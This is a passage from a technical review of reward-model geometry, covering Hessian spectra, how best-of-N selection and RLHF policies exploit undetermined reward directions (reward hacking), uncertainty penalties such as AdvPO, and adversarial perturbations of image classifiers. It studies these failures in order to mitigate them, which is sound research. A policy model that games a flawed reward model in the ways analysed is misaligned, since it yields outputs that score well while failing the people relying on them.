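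If that were true of reward models, the preference data might determine only a handful of directions. But *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025) found that keeping only the part of each update inside the leading subspace stopped the training loss from falling. *BSFA* (2025) found that updates restricted to the bulk, the directions outside that subspace, still reduced the loss. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same difference when several machines train copies of a network and average them periodically.

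A two-variable loss shows how the gradient can point mostly in one direction while the progress happens in another. Let

L = 50x² + 0.005y²,

with x = 0.1 and y = 10. Each variable accounts for half of the loss, but 99.99% of the gradient's squared length is along x. With a learning rate of 0.02, x jumps back and forth between 0.1 and −0.1 without any progress, while y slowly shrinks. All of the reduction in loss comes from y, even though the curvature along x is 10,000 times larger.

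A network can therefore learn something in far more directions than there are outliers. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models trained on preferences, though it measures the spectra of weight changes, not Hessians. A few leading components account for most of the trained behaviour. The many weaker components have little effect by themselves, but seem necessary for the model to learn a broad range of behaviour.

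### Do the outliers come from the data or from depth?

Papyan attributes the outliers to the classes in the data, and other researchers attribute them to inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) challenge the second explanation. They analyse networks with L linear layers, trained with a squared loss on inputs that vary equally in every direction they use. The target is a linear function of rank r that treats its r directions equally. They prove that r² eigenvalues become about L times larger than the other non-zero ones. Simulations with two to seven layers closely match this ratio.

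So a gap in the spectrum can occur without unbalanced data. The data still matter in this model, because r, a property of the target, sets the number of large eigenvalues. Deng and colleagues also accept that unbalanced data can cause a gap.

Depth alone would not explain the spectra of real classifiers either. Fifty linear layers would produce a ratio of 50, whereas the largest eigenvalue in the ResNet-50 measurement was about 62,000 times the median of the bulk. A target of rank 10 would also give 100 large eigenvalues, but classifiers with ten classes usually have about ten. Papyan does describe a larger group of outliers, one for each pair of classes, but a much smaller number dominate that group.

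The same mathematics shows that the number of outliers can differ from the number of directions the data determine. Suppose a deep linear network has one output and 4,096 inputs that vary independently by the same amount. Deng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it would allow the inputs to vary in only one direction here, but the calculation is similar. The data determine the slope of the score along all 4,096 inputs equally well, yet the Hessian in the network's weights has one eigenvalue L times larger than the other 4,095 non-zero ones.

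This is because the trained network uses a single combination of its inputs. Any of the L layers can change the slope along that combination, but only the first layer can add sensitivity to a new combination. Counting outliers would give one determined direction instead of 4,096.

### How many outliers should a reward model have?

Any prediction for reward models has to be inferred from classifiers. The probabilities from a classifier with k classes depend only on k − 1 independent differences between its k outputs. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on only one difference, between the scores of two responses, so the simplest prediction is one outlier. This is consistent with an example by Sagun and colleagues, in which training with a logistic loss produced one outlier on data from two clusters and none on data from a single cluster.

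Papyan's explanation suggests that there could be more than one outlier eigenvalue, even though the reward model has only one output. If preferred responses differ from rejected ones in a consistent way, the mean difference produces one large eigenvalue. But preference datasets mix different kinds of comparison. For example, annotators may choose the more accurate answer to a mathematics question and the livelier one in casual chat. Each kind of comparison could have its own mean difference, which would produce its own outlier.

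*Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) gives a theoretical analysis of a two-layer network with a single output. The leading eigenvectors of the first layer's Hessian lie close to a space spanned by two directions in the data, and those of the second layer lie close to a four-dimensional space. The number of outlier eigenvalues in a reward model's Hessian might therefore depend more on the variety of comparisons in its training data than on its having a single output.

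The closest published test seems to be *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026). They trained language models on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and estimated the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian for the final layer only. Their methods included DPO, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to changes in the language model's own probabilities, and SimPO, which uses average log-probabilities per token.

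| Method | Largest eigenvalue | Mean of the top five | Most negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | 103.4 | −143.1 |
| SimPO | 158.8 | 98.9 | −106.9 |

For DPO, the four eigenvalues after the largest average about 92, so no single outlier dominates. This is weak evidence against the simplest prediction. The final layer of a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, and we can't tell from five eigenvalues where the outliers end and the bulk begins. The eigenvalues are also averages over training batches, which can differ from the eigenvalues of the full-dataset Hessian.

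The large negative eigenvalues are another important difference from a reward head. For a linear head, H is a sum of matrices with no negative eigenvalues, so it has none either. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) also finds large negative eigenvalues in a language model with 120 billion parameters, but it measures the loss on ordinary text rather than on preferences.

Testing the prediction on a reward head would take little compute. Running the network once on each response gives every Δh, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is small enough to compute all its eigenvalues exactly. The eigenvalues would directly show how unevenly the preference pairs constrain the head, though not the rest of the network.

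### A flat loss can hide a steep score

Even if the pairs determine only a few directions, the score can be sensitive to many others, as in the earlier example where both responses in every pair had the same length. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −Σ(1 − p)Δh, a weighted sum of the differences between responses. If no pair differs along a direction v, the gradient has no component along v. Plain gradient descent then never changes wᵀv, so the trained reward model keeps its initial slope along v.

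Gur-Ari and colleagues solve a small example in which this happens. The classifier has d input features and two classes, and all the examples in a class are identical. Of its 2d weight directions, 2d − 2 are flat. Training changes the weights only along the other two, so their components along the flat directions keep their initial values.

The leftover slope can be large in a high-dimensional space. Suppose a reward head starts as a random vector of length 1 with 4,096 entries, and a developer trains it on 1,000 pairs. The training loss is exactly flat along at least 3,096 directions, and the part of the initial head in these directions has a typical length of √(3,096/4,096), or 0.87. The score's slope along a randomly chosen flat direction is about 1/64. But along the steepest one, the score rises by 0.87 for each unit that the hidden state moves, and the 1,000 comparisons give no evidence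 that this movement improves a response.

Starting the head at zero would remove this slope. With plain gradient descent, the score would then not change along the flat directions, including any along which quality changes. Adam, a common optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, can also move the head along directions that are flat in the loss, but the pairs don't determine the slope it leaves there.

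The same problem can arise in the layers below the head, whose initial weights come from pretraining. If every training pair is in English, the pairs may barely constrain how the score changes when a response switches to Welsh. That change will depend on how the pretrained network represents Welsh and how heavily the head happens to weight that representation.

The loss can curve sharply along a direction that barely affects the score. Suppose the responses in many pairs differ in their number of bullet points, but annotators don't care about bullet points. The curvature along that direction is large, but the trained weight is close to zero because the data give strong evidence that bullet points should not affect the score. The reward model is easiest to exploit along directions where the pairs barely constrain the weight and the weight happens to be large.

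## What happens along directions that the data leave open?

A reward head can keep small stray weights along directions that the data leave undetermined. Each weight may be tiny, but a hidden state has thousands of directions, so their effects can add up. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) analyses a linear model in which the resulting loss of quality has an exact formula.

### How much quality best-of-N loses

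In this model, the hidden states h of the policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is r* = w*ᵀh, and w* lies in a subspace V with far fewer dimensions than the hidden state. The learned head is w = w* + u, where u is perpendicular to V. The reward model therefore agrees with the true reward inside V, where the data determined its weights, and the stray part u adds an error outside V:

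r = r* + uᵀh.

Let s² be the variance of the true reward over the policy's responses, and ρ²s² the variance of the error uᵀh. If the two are uncorrelated, the variance of the score is s²(1 + ρ²). Write M_N for the average of the highest of N standard normal numbers, which is about 1.5 for N = 10 and 3.0 for N = 512. The result for best-of-N then follows in three steps:

1. The highest of N scores averages M_N · s · √(1 + ρ²).
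2. The true reward accounts for a share 1/(1 + ρ²) of the score's variance, so a response with score r has an expected true reward of r/(1 + ρ²).
3. The selected response therefore has an average true reward of M_N · s/√(1 + ρ²).

A perfect score would lead to an average true reward of M_N · s, so the fraction lost is

1 − 1/√(1 + ρ²).

The second term is the correlation between the score and the true reward. In this model, best-of-N achieves a fraction of the attainable quality equal to that correlation. It loses about 5% of that quality when the error has a tenth of the true reward's variance, and about 70% when the error has ten times the variance.

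### Thousands of tiny weights

Suppose the data leave 4,000 directions undetermined, responses vary along each with variance 1, and each has a stray weight of 0.02. Suppose also that w* has length 1 and the variance inside V is 1, so s² = 1. The error then has variance 4,000 × 0.02² = 1.6, and best-of-N loses about 38% of the attainable true reward.

None of these weights would look alarming by itself, because a typical change along one of the directions moves the score by 0.02, a fiftieth as much as a typical change in true quality. Setting one weight to zero would make almost no difference, and setting 1,000 of them to zero would reduce the loss only to 33%.

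A single undetermined direction with a weight of 1.26 would cause the same loss, because the formula depends only on the total variance of the error. The 4,000 weights together form one vector u of length 1.26, so a developer who knew u could remove the whole error with one edit to the reward head, like the edits for length bias and hacking patterns. But u is hard to find, because the training pairs contain almost no information about it.

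At N = 512, the selected responses differ from ordinary responses by an average of only 0.04 standard deviations along each of the 4,000 directions, but by 2.4 standard deviations along u. A developer could therefore find the drift by averaging many selected responses, then ask annotators whether it makes responses better.

The formula also gives the loss from the untrained part of a reward head. In the earlier example, a randomly initialised head still had an untrained component of length 0.87 after training on 1,000 pairs. If responses have variance 1 in every direction and the true reward is as above, that component gives ρ² = 0.76 and a loss of about 25%.

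These examples probably exaggerate the damage, because they assume that responses vary as much along undetermined directions as along determined ones. If the standard deviation along the 4,000 directions were 0.1 instead of 1, the loss would drop from 38% to 0.8%. If the training pairs came from the same policy, its responses would usually vary little along directions where the pairs vary little. Stray weights do the most damage when there are few pairs relative to the number of directions, or when the policy's responses vary in ways that the training responses did not.

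### When the error is correlated with quality

The formula requires the true reward and the error to be uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues use this condition in their proof but don't list it as an assumption, and it doesn't follow from V and u being perpendicular. For example, length and accuracy can be perpendicular directions in the hidden state even if longer responses tend to be more accurate.

If the correlation is c, the share of attainable quality that best-of-N captures becomes

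(1 + cρ) / √(1 + 2cρ + ρ²).

With ρ² = 1.6, the loss is 38% when the correlation is zero, 17% when it is +0.5, and 68% when it is −0.5. If the correlation is below −0.79, the selected responses are worse than average, and they get worse as N grows. A negative correlation is plausible whenever a shortcut uses up a limited resource that quality also requires, as when padding takes space from useful content in a response of limited length.

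### A constant shortfall is not a fall

In the basic model, best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. In the example with 4,000 directions, the average true reward of the selected response rises from 0.95 at N = 10 to 1.9 at N = 512. The attainable values are 1.5 and 3.0, so the shortfall stays at 38%. In experiments, however, accuracy often rises with N and then falls. Changing the correlation doesn't reproduce this pattern, because in the linear model with normally distributed responses, the average true reward always rises with N, always falls or never changes.

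Output quality rises and then falls only if the reward model makes a different kind of error, giving its highest scores to poor outputs, as in Wahi's toy example. If such outputs are rare, quality starts to fall only when many samples are drawn. When one response in a hundred is wrong but outscores all the others, ten samples include a wrong response about 10% of the time, and 512 samples include one over 99% of the time.

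Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large. Their analysis assumes only that the score is close to the true reward on average over the policy's responses, so rare errors can be large. They also propose a more cautious selection method whose performance does not degrade as N grows. Yu and colleagues consider that method too conservative because it restricts how far the selected responses can move from the policy's usual ones, even when the reward model scores them accurately.

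### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues propose a remedy they call caution, which subtracts a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar response. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the activations of the reward model's tenth layer. The penalty is the predictor's squared error, which should be small on responses like those it was trained on and large on unusual ones. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error as a bonus, to encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar situations.

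The theory behind the penalty relies on the same effect that leaves stray weights in a reward head. The predictor and its target both start as random networks, and the predictor trains only on responses inside V. It learns to match the target there, but its weights outside V keep their initial values, so its error grows with a response's distance from V. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, the loss of true reward stays below a bound that does not depend on N. Ordinary best-of-N loses more and more true reward in absolute terms as N grows, so the penalised version must eventually do better.

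"Eventually" can be a very long time when there are many undetermined directions. In the example with 4,000 undetermined directions, the bound is 80 even if the predictor measures distance perfectly, whereas the attainable true reward at N = 512 is only 3. The loss from ordinary best-of-N does not reach 80 until N is about 10 to the power 9,600. The bound in the paper is about 20% lower, but it includes a factor that is correct only for a single undetermined direction.

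At realistic values of N, the penalty increases the loss in this example. In 4,000 dimensions, nearly all responses are about 63.2 from V, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The responses selected at N = 512 are only about 0.04 further away, even though they have moved 2.4 standard deviations along u. The penalty therefore mostly reflects random differences in distance. At the smallest strength the theorem allows, it adds noise with variance 0.8 to the score, which raises the loss from 38% to about 46%.

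With a single undetermined direction of weight 1.26, the same penalty works well. It exactly cancels the error for the half of responses whose scores that weight raises, and it lowers the scores of the other half further. At N = 512, the loss is at most about 7%. So for a given error variance, the number of undetermined directions doesn't affect the amount of harm, but it greatly affects whether a penalty on distance can prevent it.

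### What the penalty did in practice

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and an OpenAssistant reward model based on DeBERTa. They trained the predictor on the policy's own responses to training problems from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. They measured how often the selected response was correct on GSM8K test problems, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

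| Benchmark | Score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the fall in accuracy. At N = 512, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher with the penalty than without it. The paper's text reports an improvement of 15.5%, but that figure is relative and compares the peak accuracy with the penalty to the final accuracy without it. The text also describes the improvement with N as monotonic, although accuracy with the penalty fell from 82.6% to 81.1%.

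The last column is harder to explain. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard at N = 512, adding the score halved accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model is so unreliable on these tasks that its score does more harm than good, which fits the reward model's own result of 1.7%. But then the penalty can't be working by correcting the score, because selection by the penalty alone doesn't use the score.

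Choosing responses by the penalty alone beat the best result of the reward model on all three benchmarks. The reward model's results include N = 1, which is a random choice, so responses with low penalties must have been correct more often than average. The linear model doesn't predict this. If distance from V is unrelated to the true reward, choosing the closest response is no better than choosing at random.

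Format probably explains part of this. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to end with the final number after a special marker. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave its highest score out of 1,000 responses to a wordy, wrong answer without the marker. With the penalty, that answer dropped to rank 996. In another example, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from rank 976 to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems the penalty filters out badly formatted responses. They don't report results for discarding every response without the marker and then selecting by score, which would be a useful comparison.

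When a policy is right most of the time, its typical responses are usually right, so selecting the most typical response improves accuracy for much the same reason as taking a majority vote. This helps on benchmarks with one correct answer, but it could hold a policy back on tasks where the best responses are unusual.

The experimental predictor also can't work the way the theory describes. In the theory, it trains only on responses inside V, but in the experiments it trained on samples from the policy, which in the linear model also vary outside V. A linear predictor would learn to match its target in all those directions, and the penalty would vanish. The real predictor is useful because it learns common patterns and fails on rare ones. Consistent with this, the two predictors that reproduced the activations most closely led to final accuracies of 78% and 80%, while four less accurate ones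 led to between 81% and 82%.

The reward model's activations do seem to matter, though. When the predictor learned to match a random network instead, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% in the corresponding test of the main method. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a reward model's activations help identify unusual responses and that such responses are often wrong, but only weak evidence that stray weights along undetermined directions caused the original fall in accuracy.

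### Measuring coverage in the last layer

An earlier method connects the penalty more directly to the preference data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty of a score from the last hidden state h:

U = b √(hᵀM⁻¹h), where M = λI + Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ.

The sum covers every response in the preference data, both preferred and rejected. The constant λ ensures that M has an inverse, and b sets the overall size of the uncertainty. If 10,000 training responses each extend one unit along some direction, a new response that extends one unit along it has an uncertainty of about 0.01b. If no training response extends along that direction and λ = 1, the uncertainty is b. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once, so each new response needs only a small extra calculation and no second reward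 model.

Zhang and colleagues support the formula with a theorem about infinitely wide networks that satisfy a further technical condition. For such a network, the gap between the score and the true reward is, with high probability, at most U plus a constant. In practice, they choose b by trial and error, so the formula ranks responses by uncertainty but doesn't guarantee a limit on the gap.

A more basic problem is that M records where the training responses were, but the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between the responses in each pair. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, half with two long responses and half with two short ones. If length is coded as +1 or −1, M has an entry of about 20,000 along the length direction, and the uncertainty per unit of length is only 0.007b. But no pair compares a long response with a short one, so the weight on length could take any value,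 and the theorem's bound can't hold for any fixed b.

The fix is to replace each hᵢ in the sum with the difference between the two responses. The matrix then has almost the same form as the Hessian of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the reward head. In the length example, its entry along the length direction is just λ, which correctly marks the direction as undetermined. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses this version for its Bayesian linear head, which treats the weights of the reward head as uncertain.

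### Penalising the average drift

The simplest way to use U is to subtract it from the score of each response. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic, and their method, AdvPO, penalises the policy's average response instead. Let g be the average hidden state of the policy's responses minus the average hidden state of a set of reference responses, such as the answers that annotators preferred. AdvPO considers every reward head within the range of uncertainty and trains the policy against the least favourable one. The policy then maximises

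wᵀg − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

along with the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty.

If two responses move one unit in opposite ways along a direction that the data cover poorly, each has high uncertainty, but their average has not moved. A separate penalty on each response would lower both scores, whereas AdvPO penalises the shift in the average and so lowers neither. If both responses move the same way, the average shifts and AdvPO applies a penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties.

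In the example with 4,000 undetermined directions, measuring each response's distance fails because random variation hides the drift along u. Averaging over thousands of responses would reveal the drift, because the random variation mostly cancels out. With only 64 responses, the batch size in the paper, random variation would still move the average by about 8 units, compared with a drift of 2.4. Real hidden states probably vary substantially in far fewer than 4,000 directions, which would make the drift easier to detect.

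Zhang and colleagues first checked whether U detects errors in the score. They trained a 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement, corrupted 30% of its labels, and used the labels to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained a policy against the smaller model with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a Kullback-Leibler penalty. As the score rose above the gold reward, U rose too. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models was a weaker signal, especially when the task was to summarise Reddit posts. The gold reward declined with ordinary PPO but not with AdvPO.

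A second test used reward models trained on real human preferences and compared responses from the resulting policies. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted whenever its two judgments conflicted or it called a tie. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Assistant dialogues | Reddit summaries |
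|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 to 20 | 75 to 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25 | 55 to 39 |
| PPO with U subtracted from each score | 36 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but the results don't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. On summaries, its lead over PPO fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used reference responses. In a simple sign test on the 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts, neither lead over PPO with reference responses is significant at the usual 5% level, although the two sets combined would be.

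How the final policies were chosen may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the version with the highest score on validation prompts, which tends to be heavily optimised. For AdvPO, they looked for a high score without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Choosing the PPO version by the same rule might have reduced the difference.

The benefit of averaging is also unclear. The policy with a separate penalty on each response apparently had no reference responses, so it differs from AdvPO in two ways. Comparing it with AdvPO without reference responses would be more informative, but the table of results doesn't include that comparison. The separate penalty did beat ordinary PPO, by 33.5% to 27% on dialogues and 50% to 30% on summaries. This is more direct evidence that U itself is useful.

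### Later work on uncertainty penalties

One open question was how large the penalty should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer for a score with mean μ and a normally distributed uncertainty of variance σ². They imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays a price β for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence. The worst case is an effective reward of

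μ − σ²/(2β).

With β = 0.05, an uncertainty of σ = 0.1 lowers the effective reward by 0.1 points, and an uncertainty of σ = 0.5 lowers it by 2.5. As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean. For an ensemble of reward models, the exact version of the rule approaches the lowest of their scores as β shrinks. Earlier methods that averaged an ensemble or took its minimum are therefore limiting cases of this rule.

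Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient that already limits how far the policy can move, so the penalty needs no tuning. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two coefficients could differ. The rule also depends heavily on an accurate σ, since doubling σ quadruples the penalty. They report no experiments.

*RewardUQ* tests how accurate such estimates are. It compares four methods on three preference datasets, using language models from the Qwen 3 family and reward models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. A method scored well if its confidence was higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, though an ensemble of small networks beat it on one dataset. Both methods worked much better when built on an existing reward model than on a general language model. This makes sense because they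 keep the underlying network fixed and can't add information that its hidden states lack.

Other researchers have applied the caution beyond the last layer. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) cites earlier evidence that ensembles of last layers help best-of-N only a little, while ensembles that also adapt the layers below do about as well as full ensembles. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses that are far from the initial policy's responses in a compressed latent space. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give lower scores to unfamiliar responses. Policies trained against that model did better without a Kullback-Leibler penalty than with one, whereas the original reward model was vulnerable to hacking without the penalty.

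The matrix of differences in *RewardUQ* identifies directions that the comparisons leave undetermined, and the average drift in AdvPO can detect a shift too small to notice in any single response. It would be natural to combine the two, but neither paper tests this, and *RewardUQ* doesn't train a policy with any of its uncertainty estimates.

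## Are a network's most sensitive directions the ones that attacks use?

The stray weights of the linear model do harm along directions that the training data barely constrain. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that networks are also vulnerable along directions that they have learned well and that their ordinary accuracy depends on. These experiments are better controlled than any available for reward models, because researchers can delete chosen directions from an image, or confine an attack to them, and measure the effect.

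An image classifier computes one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The difference between two class scores works much like a reward model's score. An attack changes the pixels slightly until this difference changes sign. The image has then crossed the decision boundary, the set of images for which the two scores are equal.

### Classifying and attacking along the same directions

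Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for the directions in pixel space that matter for a given class, such as "frog". Their method has three steps:

1. Take images that the network does not label as frogs, and move each one to a nearby point on the boundary with the frog class. For this they used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the boundary.
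2. At each of these points, compute the Hessian, with respect to the pixels, of the frog score minus the score of the image's original class.
3. Average the Hessians over all the images and find the eigenvectors of the average.

Moving along an eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue pushed images of all kinds into the frog class. A deer with faint diamond stripes, for example, was classified as a frog. Directions with large negative eigenvalues moved frogs out of the class, and directions with eigenvalues near zero had almost no effect over a wide range of step sizes. Subtracting a pattern usually had about the same effect as adding it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to contrast, since a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a network has to treat a pattern and its negative alike.

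They then tested whether the networks need these directions. They kept only the part of each image in the span of the d most curved directions per class and measured accuracy as d grew. In many cases relatively few directions were enough to determine the classification, while the flattest directions were far less useful. Accuracy on training and test images was almost the same along the most curved directions, so the networks had learned patterns that generalise. Overfitting appeared only along less sensitive directions.

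Attacks used the same subspaces. The more a subspace contributed to accuracy, the larger the share of a typical perturbation that lay inside it. In a more direct test, Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to one subspace at a time and measured how far it had to move an image to change the label. For this test, they ordered directions by the singular values of a matrix of stacked DeepFool perturbations, which is closely related to the averaged gradient outer product. This ordering gave the same accuracy trends as ordering by curvature. DeepFool had to move images only a short distance in subspaces that captured their recognisable content, and much further in other subspaces.

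They conclude that the directions a network uses to classify are also the ones along which it is vulnerable, so a defence that suppresses them must reduce accuracy. Part of this is true almost by definition, because a direction that never changes the scores can't be used to classify or to attack. But the networks' scores could also have changed steeply along directions in which natural images barely vary, as the scores of a reward head with stray weights would. Such directions would help an attacker without contributing to accuracy, and the projection tests suggest that they were not the main source of vulnerability.

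In a last experiment, Jetley and colleagues tested a simple defence. They shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs, enlarged them to their original size of 227 pixels a side, and gave them to the classifier AlexNet. Shrinking deletes fine detail, including part of any perturbation. The table shows accuracy on clean images and how often DeepFool perturbations, computed for the undefended network, changed the label.

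| Reduced size | Accuracy | Labels changed | Labels changed, perturbation 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% |

The defence lowers accuracy by two points and seems to stop two thirds of the attacks, but DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation that works, so removing any part of it often makes the attack fail. A longer perturbation, still only about 2% as long as the image vector, restored most of the attack's effect. The success rate in the third column rises as the images get smaller, even though shrinking them further removes more of the perturbation. Shrinking may change some labels by itself, in which case the column overstates how often the attack succeeded.

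A pattern can therefore reliably indicate a class in natural images and still be easy to add artificially. The same can be true of response length in a reward model.

### One perturbation for almost every image

Earlier work suggested that different images share vulnerable directions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a single pattern that changes the label a network gives to most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. If the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, it adds the smallest further change that does, then scales or clips the pattern to keep it within a fixed size limit.

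"Universal adversarial perturbations" describes single patterns that change a network's labels for most images they are added to. Each pattern could change a pixel value by at most 10, on a scale from 0 to 255. Patterns computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. The pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels in five others. Retraining one network on images altered with patterns from a set of ten did not help much. A newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%.

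The shortest perturbation that moves an image across the decision boundary is perpendicular to that boundary, in a direction called the normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normals for many images into a matrix and found that its singular values decreased quickly. The normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have.

In a follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) worked out what this implies. Suppose the boundary near each image is flat and one unit away, and all the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. A random step of length R in that subspace typically moves an image R/√m along its normal, so the length needed to cross the boundary grows with √m. If the random step can go in any direction in the full space of d pixel values, the length needed grows with √d instead.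 For small colour images with 3,072 pixel values and normals in 30 dimensions, a step within the subspace needs to be only about a tenth as long as one in the full space.

This explanation was incomplete, because the normals of real networks spread over too many dimensions to account for such short perturbations. The missing ingredient was curvature. Suppose the network changes its label when

F = a + κb²/2 − 1

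becomes positive, and that the image starts at a = b = 0. The slope along b is zero there, and the nearest boundary point lies one unit away along a. But a step of √(2/κ) along b, in either direction, also crosses the boundary. With κ = 0.5 that is 2 units. A direction with no slope at the original image can thus still carry an attack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that if many images share a subspace in which the boundary curves towards them like this, then random vectors from that subspace are universal perturbations. To test this on LeNet, a small classifier, they averaged the Hessians at boundary points near 100 images and drew random vectors from the span of the leading eigenvectors. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images and were a fifth as long as random noise would need to be. The original algorithm did about as well but required at least 2,000 images.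 Vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

### Slope, margin and the success of an attack

The most sensitive direction makes a good attack, but not necessarily the best one. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) stacked a hidden layer's Jacobians for 64 images and found the input pattern that, to first order, changes the layer's activations most. With each pixel changed by at most 10, their best patterns changed 52% of labels for VGG-16 and 60% for VGG-19. The universal perturbation algorithm had reached about 78% for both with the same pixel limit, but it used 10,000 images.

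Greater sensitivity didn't reliably make an attack stronger either. In VGG-19, a layer with a singular value of 785 gave a pattern that changed 60% of labels, while the pattern from a layer with a value of 1,275 changed only 33%. Singular values from different layers are hard to compare, though, because they depend on the scale of each layer's activations. Across networks, those with larger singular values tended to be fooled more often by the best patterns.

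Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, identify a second quantity that matters besides slope. Let f be the lead of the current class over its rival, and suppose the attacker can only move within some subspace. Let α be the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in this subspace. A step of length ε then lowers f by up to αε‖∇f‖, so it changes the label if

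f/‖∇f‖ ≤ αε.

The left side is the margin, roughly the distance to the boundary. The proven lower bounds on an attack's success rate follow this logic, with corrections for gradients that are weak or change along the way.

They also relate α to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which they compute after scaling each gradient to length one. If the ten largest eigenvalues add up to 0.9, at least 87% of images have half or more of their gradient's length in the corresponding ten directions. But the covariance matrix subtracts the average gradient, so it misses any slope that all images share, which is what a universal attack relies on. The averaged gradient outer product keeps that shared slope.

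When margins are small, a network can be easy to attack whatever its spectrum looks like, because an attacker doesn't need the sensitive directions. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. A random subset of that size typically contains only about a tenth of the gradient's length.

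### Fifty directions around a single image

Most of the networks in these studies are now of historical interest. The attacks also looked for directions that many images share. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, updated in November 2026, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues instead examined how many directions of attack surround one image. For each of 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions, and found all 50 for every image.

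In a linear network with ten classes, this search could find at most nine directions, because the image's class has only nine boundaries with other classes and each boundary has one normal. Finding 50 means the boundary bends around the image in many directions that the gradients at the image would not show.

Later directions were only slightly less effective than the first. The table shows how many of the 100 images kept their correct label after a step of a given length along the first or tenth direction. It compares an ordinary network with one given adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data.

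| Step length | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |

Removing the single most vulnerable direction would have protected the ordinary network very little. Adversarial training protected it much better, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.3% to 90.8%. This modest drop agrees with the prediction by Jetley and colleagues that making a network more robust reduces its accuracy.

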